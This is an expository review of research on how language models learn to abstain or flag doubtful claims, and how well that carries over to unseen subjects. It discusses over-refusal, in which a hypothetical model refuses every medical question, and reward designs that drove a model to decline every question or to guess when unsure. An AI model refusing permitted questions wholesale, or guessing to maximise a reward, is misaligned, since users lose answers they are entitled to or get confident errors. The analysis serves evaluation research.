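A model trained on questions about elections and medicine will also get questions about parking fines and residence permits. Good scores on new election questions would be weak evidence of how well it handles those. A more useful test covers an *unseen domain*, a subject absent from the method's training data.

### Building a fair test

Developers usually test a model on a random sample of questions held back from training. If training includes 900 questions about drugs and the test has another 100, a model can pass by treating the word "dose" as a cue for a warning. For a fair test, training must exclude the whole subject and closely related ones, so veterinary questions would not count as unseen for a model trained on human medicine. Because one subject may be unusually easy, researchers with six subjects can train on five, test on the sixth, and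 repeat until they have tested on all six.

The test should also pair each question that needs a warning with a nearly identical one that doesn't. For example, a parent asks how many milliliters of a children's painkiller contain 240 mg. If the parent includes the strength from the label, 160 mg in 5 ml, the model only has to calculate the answer, 7.5 ml. If the parent leaves the strength out, the model has to guess it. The two questions share a subject, a level of risk and most of their words, so a model that treats them differently can't be relying on the topic.

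A crude rule can score well on a test without twins. Suppose a medical test has 100 questions, 90 of which need a warning. One model refuses every medical question. Another judges each question separately, and correctly judges 80% of those that need a warning and 90% of those that don't. The table compares the two models on this test and on pairs of twins, assuming the second model's errors on the two halves of a pair are independent.

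| Model | Medical test | Pairs: question that needs a warning | Pairs: twin that needs none | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all medical questions | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judges each question | 81% | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The model that refuses every medical question gets the top score on the medical test but fails every pair, because each pair has one question that needs a warning and one that doesn't. Tossing a coin for each question would get about a quarter of the pairs right. The same model has no rule for parking fines, so it would give no warnings on that subject and fail every pair again.

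A comparison also needs matched coverage, because a model can catch more doubtful claims just by warning more often. Suppose training raises the share of doubtful questions that a model flags from 60% to 80%, and the share of twins from 20% to 40%. The gap stays at 40 percentage points, so the model may only have become more cautious.

The format should vary too. In Moon's experiments, adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply greatly increased abstention, and asking for a reply of a few words almost eliminated it. An evaluator who used only one format could mistake either effect for the model's judgment. The test should include short questions, long answers with a doubtful claim in the middle, and prompts that never mention the option of declining.

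### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, the broadest test considered here. They shortlisted 82 existing datasets on abstention and combined those that fit their purpose with new versions of some math and science tests. The benchmark has 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright and others that it should. The table shows the six types of question. All the examples are invented except the dog's dose.

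| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How many people will live on Mars in 2300? |
| False premise | When did Australia land its first astronaut on the Moon? |
| Stale, because the answer changed after training | Who is the current mayor of a town that has just held an election? |
| Subjective | Is Rome a nicer city than Madrid? |
| Missing details in the situation described | How much prednisone should a dog get at 5 mg per kg, with no weight given? |
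| Unclear what the user means | How long is the river? |

For the math and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues paired problems with copies in which they had deleted everything before the final question. They count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds a caveat or points out what is missing, so a partial answer with a good warning can count. The small language model that judges the replies agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

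The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model that always abstained would get a perfect score, but Kirichenko and colleagues also checked for unnecessary abstention and found it generally rare.

Results varied widely across datasets. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but some almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of clinical questions. Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the 8-billion version. On questions whose answers had changed since training, more accurate models tended to abstain less. This is worrying for questions about voter registration deadlines, since a model that knows more facts may also be more likely to give an outdated one.

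Reasoning training made two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were made from, by 24% on average. The drop also appeared in math and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer raised accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. A carefully written instruction helped the models abstain.

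*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models' activations differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, even though the models often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

### How often leading models guess

Most AbstentionBench questions have something wrong with them or missing from them. Models also fail on perfectly good questions whose answers they don't know, as a misremembered deadline shows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test run by a firm that compares AI models, measures this with factual questions about business, the humanities, science, health, law and software. One of its scores, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

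wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator is every question the model did not get right, so the rate shows how often the model answered wrongly when it should have declined. In fall 2026, leading models' rates ranged from 4% to 59%. The figures below come from two of the firm's announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

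| Model | Rate of guessing when it did not know |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

Rates can change quickly between models from the same company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The effort setting may also matter, since Artificial Analysis's current page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort. Small differences between months are hard to interpret because the firm removed the easiest questions in October.

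A low rate doesn't make a model the better choice, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15, while another gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. Their rates are 50% and 10%, but the gap is much smaller when counting only the questions they answer, of which they get 18% and 13% wrong. Under the decision rule, the first model scores higher as long as a wrong answer does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

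The firm's ranking of real models shows the same thing. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong and have a rate of guessing above 50%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%. The net score sets L at 1. At L = 20, Fable's answers would score about −161 per 100 questions, so it would do better to decline every question.

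These rates cannot show whether caution carries over to subjects absent from training, because the companies don't disclose which subjects they trained their models to be careful about. The models don't seem to have memorized the test, though, since the net scores of 86 models differed by an average of only 0.2 points between the published questions and the secret ones.

### Training on one problem with a missing fact

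The most striking evidence of transfer comes from *AbstentionOPSD*, which trained models on a single arithmetic problem. In the problem, the price of a payphone call drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, and the model is asked for the cost of a 36-minute call. The price of the first 16 minutes is missing.

The training uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" copy never changes, and its prompt includes a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information given is enough and otherwise to abstain. The "student" copy sees only the problem. At each update, the student writes 32 attempts, and the software compares the two copies' probabilities for every next token in them. Training then reduces the average of

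D = Σ s(w) log [s(w)/t(w)],

where s(w) and t(w) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token w. Nobody has to supply the right answer or mark the problem as unanswerable.

For example, suppose at some point the student gives a 90% probability to assuming a price and 10% to noting that the price is missing, while the teacher gives 40% and 60%. Then D is about 0.55, and training pushes the student toward the teacher. On a solvable problem, the instruction hardly changes what the teacher would write. If the student's probabilities are 95% and 5% and the teacher's are 94% and 6%, D is about 0.001, and training barely changes the student.

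After ten updates, the researchers tested the student, without the instruction, on 340 solvable and 404 unanswerable questions. The next table shows the share it handled correctly, by solving the solvable questions or abstaining on the unanswerable ones.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with the instruction | Trained on 1,120 problems | Trained on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7% | 75.5% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
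| Qwen3-4B | 66.9% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 83.9% | 84.7% | 87.4% |

For Qwen3-4B, training raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 47.0% to 86.1%, while correct answers to solvable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. But the instruction alone produced most of the overall gain. Training added another 4.7 percentage points for this model and 3.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the smallest model did better with the instruction than with training.

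Qwen3-4B's score rose from 63.0% to 83.3% on 424 AbstentionBench questions that the researchers treat as covering other subjects. However, 266 of these were also math questions, and only 78 were about history and 80 about graduate-level science. The table gives the results by subject, along with results for the same model trained on other prompts.

| Training prompt | All 744 questions | New math questions | History | Graduate science |
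|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payphone problem, first price missing | 86.6% | 93.2% | 74.4% | 58.8% |
| Payphone problem, first price restored | 66.1% | 65.4% | 52.6% | 35.0% |
| Which option did somebody choose under an unstated rule? | 85.3% | 90.2% | 78.2% | 71.2% |
| A request to answer "a general question", with no question | 83.2% | 88.7% | 82.1% | 70.0% |

Restoring the missing sentence removed the whole gain, even though the rest of the problem's wording stayed the same. This test applies the twin design to training, and it is good evidence that the gain came from the missing fact rather than the arithmetic. The two prompts with no subject matter did better than the payphone problem on history and science, though a ten-point difference there is only eight questions. However, a solvable problem about picking apples raised the overall score to 74.3%, so part of the effect may not depend on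 missing information.

The choice of problem also mattered. The researchers ranked the unanswerable problems by how much the student and teacher initially disagreed about them. Training on either of the two with the least disagreement had almost no effect, because both were intricate puzzles on which even the teacher did not reliably abstain.

The model seems to have had the information it needed to recognize unanswerable problems before training, which mainly taught it to act on that information. A probe fitted to the untrained Qwen3-4B separated solvable from unanswerable problems with an average AUROC of 0.957, and the same probe scored 0.955 on the trained model. Before training, the model identified the flaw in its written reasoning for 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those 316 (42.7%). After training, it did so for 16 of the 356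 questions whose flaw it identified (4.5%).

Every unanswerable question in this test has a gap in the text that a careful reader can find without knowing anything about payphones or history. The question "When does registration close in this county?" has no such gap. If the model has memorized last year's date, nothing prompts either the student or the teacher to abstain, so D is close to zero and there is nothing to train on. *AbstentionOPSD* acknowledges this limit and suggests using a stronger teacher or searching for such cases.

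### Where training carried over poorly

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) got much worse results on unseen domains in *When Silence Is Golden*. They trained small Qwen models on TimeQA, a set of questions about what was true at a certain time according to a long passage. One example is who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, when she had already divorced. A model should reply "No Answer" if the passage doesn't support an answer.

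They then tested the models on three datasets that don't depend on dates, including SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions. The table shows the models' results on SQuAD before and after training on the easier half of TimeQA.

| Model | Correctly declined, out of 1,531 | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on examples | 1,052 | 665 |
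| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 193 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on examples | 1,062 | 330 |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention. The untrained small model correctly declined 1,266 questions, but it also declined 1,047 that had answers. Fine-tuning had a better effect on the larger model, which correctly declined 869 more questions and wrongly declined 311 more. However, SQuAD resembles TimeQA in that both ask about a passage. On the exam questions in MMLU, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model declined only 42 of about 240 unanswerable questions, and it also declined 92 that it should have answered.

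The reward may explain much of the collapse. A correct answer scored up to 2 points, a correct "No Answer" scored 1, and a wrong answer or mistaken "No Answer" scored 0. Let u be the probability that a question has no answer, and r the probability that the model answers correctly if it has one. Abstaining scores u on average, and answering scores 2r(1 − u). If r is 0.9, abstaining scores higher only when u is above 0.64, but only 12.4% of the easier training questions had no answer. Wrong answers that shared words with the right one also received partial credit. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions to 50%, the model declined every question.

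In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) report some transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B partly on questions with missing or contradictory information. The first stage used about 4,600 written examples. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model earned 0.3 points for declining an unanswerable question, or 1 point if it also identified the problem correctly. They tested the model on questions like those in training and on two unfamiliar benchmarks.

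| Test | Unanswerable questions declined, before | After | Answerable questions declined, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test, similar to the training data | 9.4% | 68.1% | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Abstain-QA, unfamiliar | 30.0% | 40.1% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| SelfAware, unfamiliar | 82.3% | 91.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

The improvement on Abstain-QA was only 10 percentage points, compared with 59 on the familiar test, but it came with few extra mistaken refusals. The SelfAware result is harder to interpret because a model that had become more cautious about everything would also improve on it. Abstain-Test is a poor guide to performance in unseen domains because Liang and colleagues drew it from the same parts of AbstentionBench as the written training examples.

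The reward also teaches a model to guess when it doesn't know a fact. On an answerable question, a wrong answer earned 0 and "I don't know" lost a point, so a model unsure of a registration deadline would always do better to guess. The penalty discourages needless refusals, but it applies whenever a question has an answer, even if the model doesn't know it.

### A fixed direction and a trained judgment

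Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, offer the clearest comparison between methods. They took four sets of reading questions and asked models whether each passage contained enough information to answer. Exactly half of the passages did. They compared four ways of making that judgment with Qwen2.5-7B:

- They asked the model directly.
- They computed a fixed direction in its activations, with no further training.
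- They trained a small added network that edits the activations.
- They fine-tuned the model with LoRA.

The direction is the difference between the average activations for questions with enough information and the average for questions without it. Projecting a new question's activations onto that direction gives a score, and a cutoff turns the score into a decision. The table shows average accuracy on the dataset used to fit each method and on the other three.

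| Method | Same dataset | New dataset | New dataset, compared with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% | – |
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% | +8.9 points |
| Trained network | 84.2% | 67.8% | −3.4 points |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% | −2.3 points |

LoRA was the best method on familiar data but scored about 22 points lower on new data. One LoRA model got 99.7% right on RepLiQA, the set it had trained on, but only 69.4% on SQuAD, below the 85.6% from simply asking the untrained model. A developer who tested only on RepLiQA would have missed this drop. Luo and colleagues found similar patterns in three other models.

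Luo and colleagues gave the fixed direction an advantage by moving its cutoff to the middle of the scores on each new dataset, without making a similar adjustment to the trained methods. Moving the cutoff this way worked because they knew that half the questions lacked information. Real users don't ask doubtful and well-supported questions in equal numbers, so a developer would have to set the cutoff some other way. Two of the four datasets are also versions of the same dataset. Even so, the fixed direction is a simple difference between two averages, so it may be less likely than LoRA to pick up accidental features of one dataset. Earlier results on probes were also mixed, and more varied training data generally helped.

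### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare training against different baselines. *AbstentionOPSD*'s results look impressive compared with an untrained model, but much less so compared with the same model given a two-sentence instruction. Liang and colleagues found that five worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's correct refusals on Abstain-Test from 9.4% to 59.2%, not far below the trained model's 68.1%, though with slightly more mistaken refusals. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the trained judgments did worse than simply asking the model. Training may add fairly little to an ability that a prompt can already bring out.

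How much new behavior the model has to learn may also matter. *AbstentionOPSD* uses ten small updates to train the model toward what it already does when told it may abstain. The model trained with LoRA learned a judgment from 2,000 labeled examples and could use any pattern that fit them, including patterns found only in that dataset. Zhou and colleagues' reward favored answering. These differences don't involve the subjects of the training questions, so training on a wider range of subjects might not fix them.

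The tests also differ in what they hold constant. In the *AbstentionOPSD* test, the subject changes from payphones to history, but the defect is nearly always missing information, often because somebody deleted the start of a question. Abstain-QA and SelfAware change both the subject and the kind of unanswerable question. A model may have learned to spot deleted text in any subject without learning anything about outdated facts. A thorough test would hold out entire types of doubt as well as subjects, for example by training on missing details and testing on facts that have changed.

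The models differ too. The Qwen3 models write long reasoning in which they often notice the flaw, while Zhou and colleagues' main model had 1.5 billion parameters and needed written examples before reinforcement learning worked. Nobody has run the four methods on the same models and questions, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

### Why guarantees fail on a new subject

Some methods promise a limit on the error rate, which would be valuable if the promise extended to new subjects. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe one that works with any confidence signal. The developer first collects the model's answers to a sample of questions with known answers, then tries K possible cutoffs. If n answers pass a cutoff and e of them are wrong, the true error rate at that cutoff is very likely to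 be below

e/n + √[log(K/δ)/(2n)],

where δ is the accepted chance that the promise fails. The developer picks the cutoff that lets through the most answers while keeping this bound within the error budget.

Suppose the developer tries 100 cutoffs and accepts a 5% chance of failure. At one cutoff, 2,000 answers pass and 100 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 5%. The second term adds 4.4 points, and the total of 9.4% is within a budget of 10%.

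The proof assumes that future questions come from the same source as the sample. A change in the mix of subjects violates this assumption. If 4% of accepted trivia answers and 20% of accepted legal answers are wrong, a sample of accepted answers that is 80% trivia and 20% law has an error rate of 7.2%. If the accepted answers among real users are 20% trivia and 80% law, the error rate is 16.8%, with the same model and cutoff. In experiments by Salem and colleagues, a shift of this kind caused the error rate to exceed the error budget.

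A subject missing from the sample causes a worse problem, because the data don't show how often the model errs there at a given level of confidence. Moon's external threshold failed this way when it moved from one set of factual questions to another. Separate cutoffs for each group don't solve the problem. Salem and colleagues drop any group with fewer than 30 labeled questions and apply the cutoff of the broader group that contains it, so a question about tenancy law would get the general cutoff, which may be far too permissive.

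Small samples can cause the standard method to exceed its limit even when the subject is not new. With roughly 590 labeled science questions, it exceeded its 10% limit in 11% of trials for one model, when it was supposed to do so in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues could restore the limit after a change in the prompt by collecting new labeled answers, but the developer has to know that something has changed.

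A developer can still get a rough idea of how large the problem may be by leaving out each available subject in turn, setting the cutoff on the rest, and measuring the error rate on the subject left out. If the worst error rate is 18% when the limit is 10%, the next new subject could easily be as bad. This method provides no mathematical guarantee.

### Varying knowledge, stakes and access together

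AbstentionBench varies whether a question has a supportable answer, RiskEval varies the penalty for an error, and When2Tool varies whether a task needs a tool. None of them varies the model's knowledge, the stakes and the availability of a check together. A test that did could use sets of eight conversations about the same kind of fact, such as the deadline for appealing a parking fine.

Half of the questions in each set would be about deadlines from a group that the model recalls correctly 99% of the time, and the other half about deadlines from a group it recalls correctly 90% of the time. The user would either be writing a quiz or have a fine that doubles next week, with no mention of penalties for the model. A search tool would either work or be unavailable. With L at 1 for the quiz and 20 for the fine, and a deduction of 0.3 points per check, the decision rule gives the following responses.

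| Model's memory | Stakes | Search works | No search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time | Low | Answer | Answer |
| Right 99% of the time | High | Answer | Answer |
| Right 90% of the time | Low | Answer | Answer |
| Right 90% of the time | High | Search, then answer | Flag the date or leave it out, and say where to check |

Only one of the eight conversations calls for a warning, so a model that searched correctly but never warned anyone would score 88% on average, and one that warned every time would score 13%. Researchers should therefore count a set as passed only if the model handles all eight conversations correctly. Under this rule, a model that is right 95% of the time in each conversation would pass only 66% of the sets if its errors were unrelated.

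The groups of facts would have to differ by model, because each model knows different things. Researchers could find these groups by asking each model many similar questions without search and grading the answers. They would also need people to confirm that the high-stakes situations are serious, and a simple classifier to check that single words don't reveal the right response. Some conversations should include a search tool that returns last year's page, instead of having no search tool, since models handle failures badly when there is no error message.

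To test whether a model has learned a general sense of when a claim needs checking, researchers could train it on elections and medicine and test it on parking fines, residence permits and tenancy law. With 200 sets on each of these three subjects, the margin of error on each subject's pass rate would be about 7 percentage points. Researchers should also run the same sets on the model without this training, adding a short instruction to flag important facts that it can't check, because a plain prompt has been hard to beat on new subjects.
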